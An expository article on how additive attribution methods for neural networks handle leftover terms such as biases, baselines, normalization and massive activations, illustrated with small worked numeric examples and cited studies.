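# Leftover terms in additive attributions of neural network outputs

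## How an output is split into contributions, and what is left over

An additive attribution splits a neural network's output among parts of the network or of its input. Each part gets a number, called its contribution, and the contributions should add up to the output or to a change in the output. A doctor might use one to see how much each region of a scan added to the score for a disease, and a researcher might use one to see how much each internal part of a language model added to the score of the next word. Usually some of the output belongs to none of the parts, and methods differ in what they do with this leftover.

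A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a learned constant called a bias, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of $m$ layers as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m,$$

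where the $W$s are weights, the $b$s are biases and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The biases keep their values whatever the input is.

The last layer of a neural network produces one score per class in a classifier, or one per token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Attributions usually split a logit rather than a probability.

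The parts that receive contributions are called components. They can be input features, such as pixels or tokens, or internal parts, such as neurons, layers or attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a transformer, the design behind most language models). Transformers suit this kind of attribution because every layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum over components.

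One reason to require that contributions sum to the output is that people sometimes use the output as a quantity. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from a person's credit features. If the contributions add up to the premium, each is an amount of money. Another reason is that a share, such as half, has to be a share of some total. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in the language model Qwen, 14 attention heads carry half of the "direct swing" in the gap between two answers' logits, and 46 carry 80%.

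### The general form and its two totals

The general form is

output = constant + sum of contributions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define additive feature attribution by the formula $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. (Here $\phi_i$ is a contribution, unrelated to the nonlinear function above.) The value of $g$ should equal the network's output when every component is present, and it is just the constant $\phi_0$ when every component is absent.

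Completeness means that the contributions sum to a stated total. The total can be either the whole output, $f(x)$, or the output minus the output at a baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$. The baseline $x'$ is a reference input that represents absence or neutrality, such as a black image.

The choice matters even for a network that ignores its input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider a function that always returns the same nonzero number $c$. No feature affects the output, so a method that gives irrelevant features zero must give every feature zero, and the contributions sum to zero instead of $c$. Therefore, no method can both give irrelevant features zero and make the feature contributions alone add up to $f(x)$ for every function. Subtracting the baseline removes the contradiction, because the contributions then need to sum to $c - c = 0$.

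Completeness also does not determine the individual contributions. It gives one equation for $d$ unknowns, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, infinitely many lists of contributions have the right sum.

### Four treatments of the same 5

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5$ outputs 16 at the input (4, 1). Multiplying each input value by its weight gives contributions of 8 from $x_1$ and 3 from $x_2$. The remaining 5 is the bias, which belongs to neither input.

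One can list the bias separately, giving 8, 3, and a bias of 5. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) argues for this on the grounds that a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, so $D$ scores cannot summarize it. The tool *reward-lens* (2026) does the same for reward models, which score a language model's answers. It returns one signed number for the embedding (the input's initial vector), two for each layer, and the bias. This treatment leaves nothing out, but the bias doesn't correspond to anything in the input.

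One can drop the bias of 5 and report only 8 and 3, which sum to 11. Gradient times input, which multiplies each input value by the output's derivative with respect to it, does this here. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, write that the bias is "usually overlooked in attribution methods". Dropping it doesn't change which input added more in this example, but it does distort the inputs' shares. $x_1$ supplies 8/11, or 73%, of the reported sum, but only half of the real output.

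In a deep network the leftover can be much larger. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, ran a photograph of a gazelle through the image classifier ResNet-50, which gave the correct class a score of 18.3. For each layer, the sum of the activations' contributions without the biases was far from 18.3, and for many layers it was negative. Grabska-Barwińska nevertheless concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Removing the biases and retraining the network made the contributions add up to the score but did not improve the best visual explanations.

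One can divide the bias of 5 equally between the two inputs. Each share is 2.5, so the contributions are 10.5 and 5.5, which sum to 16. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) use this rule for a linear classifier in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They also show a rule that splits the whole output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's part, which here gives about 11.6 and 4.4. These also sum to 16, but they present the rule as a warning. At the input (4, −1), the output is 10 and $x_2$ lowers it by 3, yet the proportional rule gives $x_2$ a contribution of about +2.7. Equal shares give −0.5, which has the correct sign. However, under equal shares, a third input with weight zero would receive a third of the bias, about 1.7, even though it has no effect on the output.

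Subtracting the output at a baseline, $f(x')$, from $f(x)$ also removes the bias of 5, since both include it. With baseline (0, 0), the total to explain is 16 − 5 = 11 and the contributions are 8 and 3. Dropping the bias gave the same contributions, but now they add up to the stated total. With baseline (3, 0), the output at the baseline is 11, the total to explain is 5, and the contributions are 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 and 3 × (1 − 0) = 3. $x_2$ now contributes more than $x_1$, although the model and the input are unchanged, because the contributions now explain why the output is 16 rather than 11, and $x_1$ was already at 3 in the baseline.

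| Treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Reported constant | Sum of the two contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the bias separately | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Drop it | 8 | 3 | none | 11 |
| Divide it equally | 10.5 | 5.5 | none | 16 |
| Split the output by absolute size | 11.6 | 4.4 | none | 16 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Baseline (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 11 | 5 |

The baseline removes the bias from the contributions but leaves a constant, the output at the baseline, which is easy to confuse with the bias. Lundberg and Lee state a result for linear models in which each contribution is the weight times the input's difference from its average, and the constant is the bias $b$. These terms sum to the output only if the weighted averages sum to zero. If the averages are (3, 0), the contributions are 2 and 3, and adding the bias of 5 gives 10 instead of the actual output, 16. The constant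 has to be 11, the average output, which agrees with the general definition elsewhere in the same paper.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, since the contributions then split $f(x)$ itself. In the example, (−1, −1) is such a baseline and gives contributions of 10 and 6. Another is (−2.5, 0), which gives 13 and 3. Both pairs sum to 16, so the 5 has been divided between the inputs, and the choice of baseline determines each input's share.

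Turning a split of the whole output into a split of a difference is easier. Equal shares give 10.5 and 5.5 at (4, 1), and 8.5 and 2.5 at (3, 0). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 and 3, the same as with the baseline. For this reason Grabska-Barwińska calls completeness with respect to $f(x)$ the stronger requirement.

### Other kinds of leftover

A bias is the simplest leftover. Real networks have at least six kinds:

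- Bias terms are learned constants inside the layers, and they affect the output although no input supplies them.
- The baseline output, $f(x')$, stays unexplained whenever a method accounts only for the change from a baseline.
- Interactions arise when the effect of one component depends on another, so that some of the output belongs to the pair and to neither alone.
- The normalization scale is the number by which a transformer divides its residual stream before computing logits, and since it depends on the whole stream, every component affects it.
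- The softmax constant is the term, shared by all classes or tokens, that one subtracts from a logit to get the logarithm of a probability.
- Reconstruction error appears when the components are learned features that only approximate an activation, and it is whatever they fail to reproduce.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) lists reconstruction error separately. In one worked case, the contributions total 4.35 logits, of which 0.09 belong to no feature. Interactions tend to be divided among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where neither input has any effect without the other. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along the path from a baseline to the input, assigns 1/2 to each of $x_1$ and $x_2$ if the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0).

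The usual approach is to hold the normalization scale fixed at its value in the actual run. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this, and the contributions then add up to the logit. But contributions can add up exactly and still assign credit wrongly. *READ* (2026), a paper on models that process video, describes a token that only stretches or shrinks the residual stream. Normalization undoes this, so the token leaves the logit unchanged, yet it gets credit in a split that reproduces the logit exactly.

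### Leftovers that stay constant and leftovers that vary

In the linear example, the 5 is the same at every input, so it cannot explain why the output is 16 at (4, 1) but 11 at (3, 0). A constant leftover helps explain how large an output is, but it cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) writes a language model's logits as the normalized final state times a matrix, plus a bias vector with one entry per token. A token's entry is the same on every prompt, so it cancels when one compares that token's logit on two prompts. It does not cancel when one compares two tokens on the same prompt, because their entries can differ. The softmax constant is the same for every token on a given prompt but changes from prompt to prompt, so it cancels between tokens on the same prompt but generally not between prompts.

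Biases deeper in the network are harder to ignore because their contributions depend on the input, even though the parameters are constant. If we apply a ReLU to the example, the output becomes $\max(0, 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5)$. At (4, 1), the output is still 16 and the bias still contributes 5. At (−4, 0), the sum inside the ReLU is −3, so the output is 0 and the bias contributes nothing. In a deep network, this happens at every unit. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that leaving out the bias is therefore not harmless in a network, although it looks so in a linear model, because the hidden biases do not combine into one fixed number.

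Whether the baseline output varies with the input depends on the choice of baseline. It is a fixed number if the baseline is a black image for every photograph, but it changes with the photograph if the baseline is a blurred copy of that photograph. Interactions, the normalization scale and reconstruction error generally vary with the input, so they can partly explain why two inputs get different outputs.

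Part of a named component's contribution can also be nearly constant. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced credit through the language model GPT-2 small on sentences that it should complete with the right person's name. They repeated the analysis on matched sentences without that task. Components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier experiments had tied to the task appeared in the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched sentences. The frequency barely changed for components in the first layer, which receive high credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compare these first-layer components to a bias term. Their high credit looked no different from that of other components when only the task sentences were analyzed.

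## Bias terms inside a network and networks trained without them

Since a hidden bias reaches the output only through active units, its contribution can change from one input to the next. A network with one input and one hidden unit shows how:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(3x - 1) + 4$$

An example network has one input $x$, one hidden ReLU unit, an input weight of 3, a hidden bias of −1, an output weight of 2 and an output bias of 4. At $x = 1$, the hidden unit receives 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is 2 × 2 + 4 = 8. The input contributes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, the hidden bias 2 × (−1) = −2, and the output bias 4. At $x = 0.2$, the hidden unit receives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 4, all from the output bias.

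| $x$ | From the input | From the hidden bias | From the output bias | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Together the biases contribute 2 when the hidden unit is active and 4 when it is not, so no single constant can represent them. The contributions also jump at $x = 1/3$, although the output is about 4 on either side. Just below that point the input and the hidden bias both contribute 0, and just above it the input contributes 2 and the hidden bias −2.

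The hidden bias affects the output at $x = 0.2$ even though its contribution is 0, because it keeps the unit off. Without it, the unit would receive 0.6 and the output would be 5.2.

### The exact identity for ReLU networks

Any ReLU network has a split like this, and the split is exact. At a given input, ReLU multiplies each number by either 1 or 0. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer use this to write out the network layer by layer in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021). Put the ones and zeros for hidden layer $l$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_l$, so that the layer computes $h_l = D_l(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$. A network with two hidden layers, output weights $w$ and output bias $c$ then computes

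$$f(x) = w^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x + w^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + w^\top D_2 b_2 + c.$$

The first term comes from the input and the rest from the biases. A bias in the first layer has to pass through its own unit ($D_1$) and then through at least one active unit in the second layer ($D_2$). If no unit sits exactly at zero, a small enough change in the input or in a bias switches nothing on or off. The factor in front of $x$ is therefore the derivative of the output with respect to $x$, and the factor in front of each bias is the derivative with respect to that bias. Writing $b$ for all the biases in the network,

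$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

This is Proposition 3 of Srinivas and Fleuret, who call the two sets of terms together the full gradient. The first term is the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions, and the second is exactly what that sum leaves out.

Their own proof uses scaling. Multiplying the input and all the biases by the same positive factor $k$ multiplies the values in every layer by $k$, so $f(kx; kb) = k f(x; b)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives the identity. The scaling property also applies to networks without biases.

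The total of the bias contributions means more than the individual ones, because only the total is determined by the function the network computes around the input. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) arranges the identity as a matrix with one row per class, one column per input value and a last column for all the biases together, so that each row adds up to a logit. Armenta proves that two ReLU networks have the same matrix at an input if they compute the same function around it (again provided no unit is at a switching point), even if their weights or architectures differ. The individual bias contributions can still differ. For instance, $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 10 - \mathrm{relu}(10 - x)$ are the same function for $x$ below 10. At $x = 3$ the input contributes 3 in both, but the first has no biases, while in the second the inner bias contributes −10 and the outer one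 +10.

The leftover also depends on which layer supplies the components. In the second network at $x = 3$, the hidden unit has the value 7 and contributes −7, and the output bias contributes 10. The leftover is 10 if the component is the hidden unit and 0 if it is the input. Grabska-Barwińska states that, for a general network, the contributions of the activations in any one layer, plus those of the biases in all later layers, equal the class score. She also suggests that an arrangement like the second network's explains why the activations of many layers in ResNet-50 had negative sums. With a large enough bias, a ReLU unit can carry a positive value through a negative weight, and later biases restore the sign.

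### Biases that are not bias parameters

Looking only for parameters named "bias" misses some of the constants. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, a layer that subtracts an average $\mu$ from each unit's value, divides by a standard deviation $s$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. After training, $\mu$ and $s$ are fixed numbers, so the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,z + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\right).$$

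The term $\beta - \gamma\mu/s$ is a bias. With $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 3$, $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it equals −5.8, although the explicit bias, $\beta$, is 0.2. Srinivas and Fleuret report that in practical networks, implicit biases like this one are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Curved activation functions produce another kind of leftover term, because the tangent line at the current input generally doesn't pass through the origin. For example, SiLU (also called Swish), which many language models use, multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$. At $z = 1$ its output is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93. The slope times $z$ is also 0.93, so the identity needs an extra term of −0.20. At $z = 3$ the extra term is −0.41. Srinivas and Fleuret count these terms as biases, which keeps the sum exact for any activation function, but the terms change with the input and are not parameters of the network.

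Using the ratio of the unit's output to its input, instead of the slope, avoids the extra term. At $z = 1$ this ratio is 0.73, and 0.73 × 1 reproduces the output with nothing left over. Armenta's matrix uses this ratio in its general form. For ReLU the ratio and the slope are equal, so the choice matters only for curved functions, where it changes both the contributions of the inputs and the size of the leftover.

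### From the identity to the FullGrad map

In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, each bias acts at every position. Its contributions therefore form a map that one can lay over the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these maps with the gradient-times-input map into a single picture of importance, which they call FullGrad:

$$S(x) = \psi(\nabla_x f \odot x) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c \in l} \psi\big(f^b(x)_c\big)$$

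Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $f^b(x)_c$ is the map of bias contributions for channel $c$ of layer $l$, where a channel is the output of one filter. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image.

These steps break the identity. In the example at $x = 1$, the contributions of 6, −2 and 4 add up to 8, but their absolute values add up to 12. Rescaling then gives a channel with tiny contributions the same range as one with huge contributions. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. The underlying list of input and bias contributions is complete, but the picture isn't, and Srinivas and Fleuret describe it as approximate. (They also prove that no map with one number per input can have all the properties of the full list.)

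FullGrad nevertheless did well in their tests. When they blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, the output of the classifier VGG-16 changed less with FullGrad's scores than with those of the other methods, which suggests that FullGrad was better at finding unimportant pixels. In another test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from images in a smaller dataset and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell the most when FullGrad chose the pixels. However, neither test depends much on the sign of a contribution. The sign matters more when the task is to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels, and there a version of FullGrad that kept the signs and skipped the rescaling performed much better.

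It is also unclear whether the biases explain FullGrad's success. Grabska-Barwińska compared maps made from bias contributions with maps made from activation contributions, and the activation maps were better at locating what mattered to the classifier in every layer of VGG-16. The sum of the activation maps from only the top three layers also outperformed her implementation of FullGrad, which combined biases by layer rather than by channel. She attributes FullGrad's success to combining many layers rather than to the exact sum.

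### Setting the biases to zero

How much a network depends on its biases is easy to test crudely. Grabska-Barwińska took over 20 published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and set all their biases to zero, including the ones implicit in batch normalization. Most of the networks stopped working. The exceptions were the six without batch normalization: AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1. All but one of these lost less than 1% in accuracy. (The main text names CaffeNet as the one that lost more, while the supplement names the Caffe version of InceptionV1.)

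The biases still contributed to the scores of those six networks. Without biases, their outputs were close to the original outputs multiplied by a constant below 1. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which class comes first, so the networks kept their accuracy but became less certain. An attribution meant to explain the size of a logit still has to account for the difference between the two outputs.

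The failures of the batch-normalized networks also don't show that their architectures need biases. These networks learned their weights for values with the average subtracted, and setting the biases to zero puts that average back at every layer. To test whether the biases were necessary, Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank them while training the network to match its original outputs. VGG-16 recovered its accuracy fully, and ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization, recovered more than 99% of it. So a network with ResNet-50's architecture can do nearly as well without biases, even though the original trained network needed them.

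The retrained ResNet-50 gave the photograph of a gazelle a score of 20.2, and the contributions of each layer's activations now summed to exactly 20.2. This made it possible to test whether complete contributions produce better maps. The test removed pixels, starting with those a map ranked lowest, until the classification changed. A good map should let the test remove more of the image than a map borrowed from another photograph does.

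By this measure, the signed maps improved in most layers of ResNet-50. The exceptions included the top two layers, which gave the best maps before and after. Grabska-Barwińska concludes from this that completeness is not essential.

This conclusion is reasonable for ranking the regions of an image, which is the task she tested. The test provides little evidence about whether the contributions are the right size, since doubling all of them would leave the ranking, and therefore the result, unchanged. Retraining also has the drawback that the complete contributions explain the new network rather than the original. In the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the correlation between the maps from the two networks was only about 0.3.

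### Networks trained without biases

If biases are mostly dispensable, one can leave them out from the start. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) do this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* to reduce the computation that attributions require. They wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalize a network for relying on an unwanted feature, which means computing them at every step. Integrated gradients gives attributions that sum to the right total, but it needs many gradient calculations per input (they used 128). Gradient times input needs only one, but its attributions generally don't sum to that total.

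With biases, the two methods can disagree completely. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is 0 and the full gradient assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer bias. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 assigns the whole output to the input, because moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to list the bias, since the answer then doesn't depend on a baseline.

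Without biases the disagreement disappears. A ReLU network with no biases is homogeneous, meaning that $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for every $\alpha \geq 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,(\partial_i F)(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\partial_i F(x), \quad\text{so}\quad (\partial_i F)(\alpha x) = \partial_i F(x) \text{ for } \alpha > 0.$$

The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line and multiplies by the input value, and the average of a constant is that constant:

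$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 (\partial_i F)(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\partial_i F(x).$$

The right-hand side is gradient times input. Since $F(0) = 0$, the contributions sum to the whole output, not just to a change in it. In the first example of this section, integrated gradients from 0 to 1 attributes 4 to the input, while gradient times input attributes 6. Integrated gradients gives 4 because the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 6 for the rest. Without the two biases, the function is $6x$ for positive $x$, and both methods give 6.

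Hesse and colleagues prove a more general version. If $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by $k$. For the product $x_1 x_2$, where $k = 2$, gradient times input at (2, 3) gives 6 to each factor and a total of 12, twice the output. Removing biases is therefore not enough to make gradient times input sum to the output. Multiplying a layer's input by a positive factor also has to multiply its output by the same factor, as it does for ReLU, bias-free convolutions, average pooling and max pooling.

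One study trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. The ResNet-50 was a variant with no normalization layers. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct class is among the five the network scores highest.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Gap between the attributions with biases | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
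| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the average difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients, as a percentage of the latter. The gap that remains without biases comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. The measure divides by each pixel's own integrated gradient, so pixels with almost no contribution can dominate the average, and a gap of 93.8% doesn't mean that 93.8% of the score went to the wrong pixels. Still, the two methods clearly gave different answers with biases and the same answer without them.

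Removing the bias terms causes a small but not always negligible loss in accuracy. For ResNet-50, the share of photographs with no correct class in the top five rose from 7.4% to 8.9%. But the bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy when the contrast of every image was scaled down, because the scaling multiplies all its logits by the same factor. The regular AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply under the same change.

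Attributions for a network without biases still use a zero baseline, although nobody has to choose it explicitly. A pixel with the value zero always gets a contribution of zero, even if that value is what identifies the object, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead. The contributions therefore depend on which input value is encoded as zero, and if the inputs are shifted by a constant, the network needs a bias again to produce the same output.

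Networks without biases can still have interactions between inputs. For example, a ReLU network without biases can compute the smaller of two positive numbers as $x_1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and both gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero assign all of it to $x_2$. Yet setting $x_1$ to zero also reduces the output to 0. The contributions sum to the output with no leftover term, but they don't show that the output depends on both inputs.

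Finally, a network can make a substitute for the missing constant. Hesse and colleagues suspect that their bias-free networks compensate by some kind of averaging within layers, though they didn't test this. Anything that is the same in every input could act as a substitute, and there is good evidence that this happens in language models.

### Language models without bias parameters

Many recent language models with downloadable weights have no bias parameters in their linear layers. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, works with Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, and shows that one can write their computation on a given text as a sum over tokens,

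$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $J_i$ is a matrix, and $y$ is the final vector from which the model computes its logits. The formula has no constant term. It matched the models' actual output vectors to about one part in a million at standard (32-bit) precision, which leaves no room for a bias contribution of any importance.

Golden started with image denoisers by Mohan and colleagues. These are ReLU networks without biases, so multiplying the ordinary derivative by the input reproduces the output. Golden found that this fails in a transformer, even when there are no biases. One reason is RMSNorm, the layer that divides a vector by its typical size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input for this layer sums to zero, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The attention weights and activation functions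 also don't scale with their inputs as this method requires.

Golden treats these parts as constants when taking the derivative: the normalization scale, the weights that attention assigns to each token, and the SiLU half of each feed-forward unit. In a Llama model, a feed-forward unit multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, one of which has gone through SiLU. Holding the SiLU number constant makes the unit linear in the other.

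The result is exact, but it requires choosing which number to freeze. If the two numbers are 2 and 3, the unit's output is 6, and freezing the 2 sends all 6 back through the path that produced the 3. Freezing the 3 and replacing SiLU by its ratio would reproduce the output equally well, but send the 6 back along the other path. Neither version has a leftover, but they can give the tokens different contributions. Each $J_i$ also depends on the entire text. Golden notes that the matrices hold only at the input where they are computed and would be very different at a nearby one. They take the model's attention weights as given, so no token gets credit for setting those weights.

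### Large activations that act as biases

A constant can also reach the output of a bias-free model through its activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and the first period or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical value was about 0.2.

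Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing them at the layer where they first appear and then running the rest of the model. Setting the four values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being present but very little on how they vary between texts, so they act like a bias.

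Massive activations affect other tokens through attention. Each attention head adds up vectors from earlier tokens, with weights that sum to 1. The tokens with massive activations get most of this weight, and their part of the sum is nearly identical at every position where the head computes an output, so it works like a constant added to that output. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an extra learned vector in each head to serve as this constant, the massive activations did not develop.

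The claim does not hold equally for all models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
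| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the large values with their averages is harmless in every model. But in Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, setting them to zero is nearly harmless too, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the large values serve as an important bias in these models. Owen and colleagues could not find a clear predictor of which models will break. They also found that adding explicit biases to attention does not always prevent massive activations.

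Massive activations do not simply replace missing bias parameters. GPT-2 has biases and still develops massive activations, while Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-7B, which belongs to one of the families that Golden's bias-free formula fits. The design of the normalization seems to matter more. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. In the standard version, the largest activation reached 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second normalization at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 and improved the perplexity slightly, to 9.8. The ResNet-50 result was similar. Removing its constants can make a finished network collapse, although training could have produced an equally good network without them.

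Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced how the huge values arise in existing models. An early feed-forward block produces them when its input points in a particular direction, and a late block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. In between, RMSNorm divides the token's vector by its size, which comes almost entirely from the huge values. This shrinks the other values to nearly zero, so different tokens end up with almost the same normalized vector. They call these vectors "implicit parameters".

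More than 98% of the vocabulary triggers massive activations when placed first in the text, but few tokens do so elsewhere. The mechanism may be simple. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), massive activations appear once a single coordinate of the block's input passes a threshold. Their size is nearly fixed, but whether they appear depends on the input, as with a hidden bias in a ReLU network. For example, LLaMA2-7B has two massive activations instead of four when the text has no period or line break.

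The effect also occurs outside standard transformers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that replace most full attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. On a short example text, large values again appeared at the first token and the first period, the positions that receive the most attention. When full attention layers were rare, the values spiked just before each of them instead of staying high throughout the middle of the network.

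These constants are harder to see in an attribution than a bias parameter is, because they come through a component. In a standard language model, the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so everything computed at the first position depends only on the first token. If every text starts with the same special marker, as is common, the vectors at that position are always the same, and only the weight they get at later positions changes. A method that splits the output among tokens will credit this constant to the marker and report no leftover. In Golden's decomposition, the matrix for the first token had the largest singular values (a measure of how strongly a matrix can stretch a vector) in the models he compared. Golden attributes this to the encoding of position. Massive activations at the first token could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate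 the two explanations.

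## Rules that divide the bias among the inputs

Splitting an output among tokens happens to credit the constant from massive activations to the first token. Other methods deliberately assign constants to the inputs so that the inputs' contributions add up to the whole output. They use several rules, which can give different results even for a single neuron.

Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, add 5 and −3 to a neuron and its bias adds 2, so the neuron outputs 4.

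| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Sum of the two inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the bias separately | 5 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Divide it equally | 6 | −2 | none | 4 |
| Divide it by absolute size | 6.25 | −2.25 | none | 4 |
| Rescale the inputs | 10 | −6 | none | 4 |

The contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 5 and −3, so dividing the bias in proportion to their absolute sizes gives $x_1$ five eighths of it and $x_2$ three eighths. Rescaling multiplies both contributions by the same number so that they sum to the output. The contributions sum to 2 and the output is 4, so both contributions double.

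Rescaling is the riskiest of these rules because it can inflate the contributions or reverse their signs. With a bias of 2, contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1 while the output is 2.1, so rescaling multiplies them by 21, giving 105 and −102.9. With the same bias, contributions of 5 and −6 sum to −1 while the output is 1, so the multiplier is −1. The input that raised the output then gets −5, and the one that lowered it gets +6.

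### Relevance that stops at a bias

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, starts from the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a unit is called its relevance. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j.$$

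The LRP literature calls completeness "conservation", meaning that the relevance should have the same total in every layer.

With the bias in the denominator, this formula does not conserve relevance. If the neuron above has a relevance of 4, $x_1$ gets 5/4 of it, which is 5, $x_2$ gets −3, and the bias gets the remaining 2. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats the bias as an extra neuron whose value is always 1. This neuron has no inputs to pass its share to, so the relevance gets "trapped" there. The inputs together receive the fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of the relevance, which is one half here. The fraction can also exceed 1. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs 1 and the inputs together receive twice its relevance.

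In a deep ReLU network, LRP with this formula gives the same contributions as gradient times input, which follows from a proof in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Each bias absorbs relevance equal to the bias times the output's derivative with respect to it, so the total relevance lost is the bias part of the full gradient.

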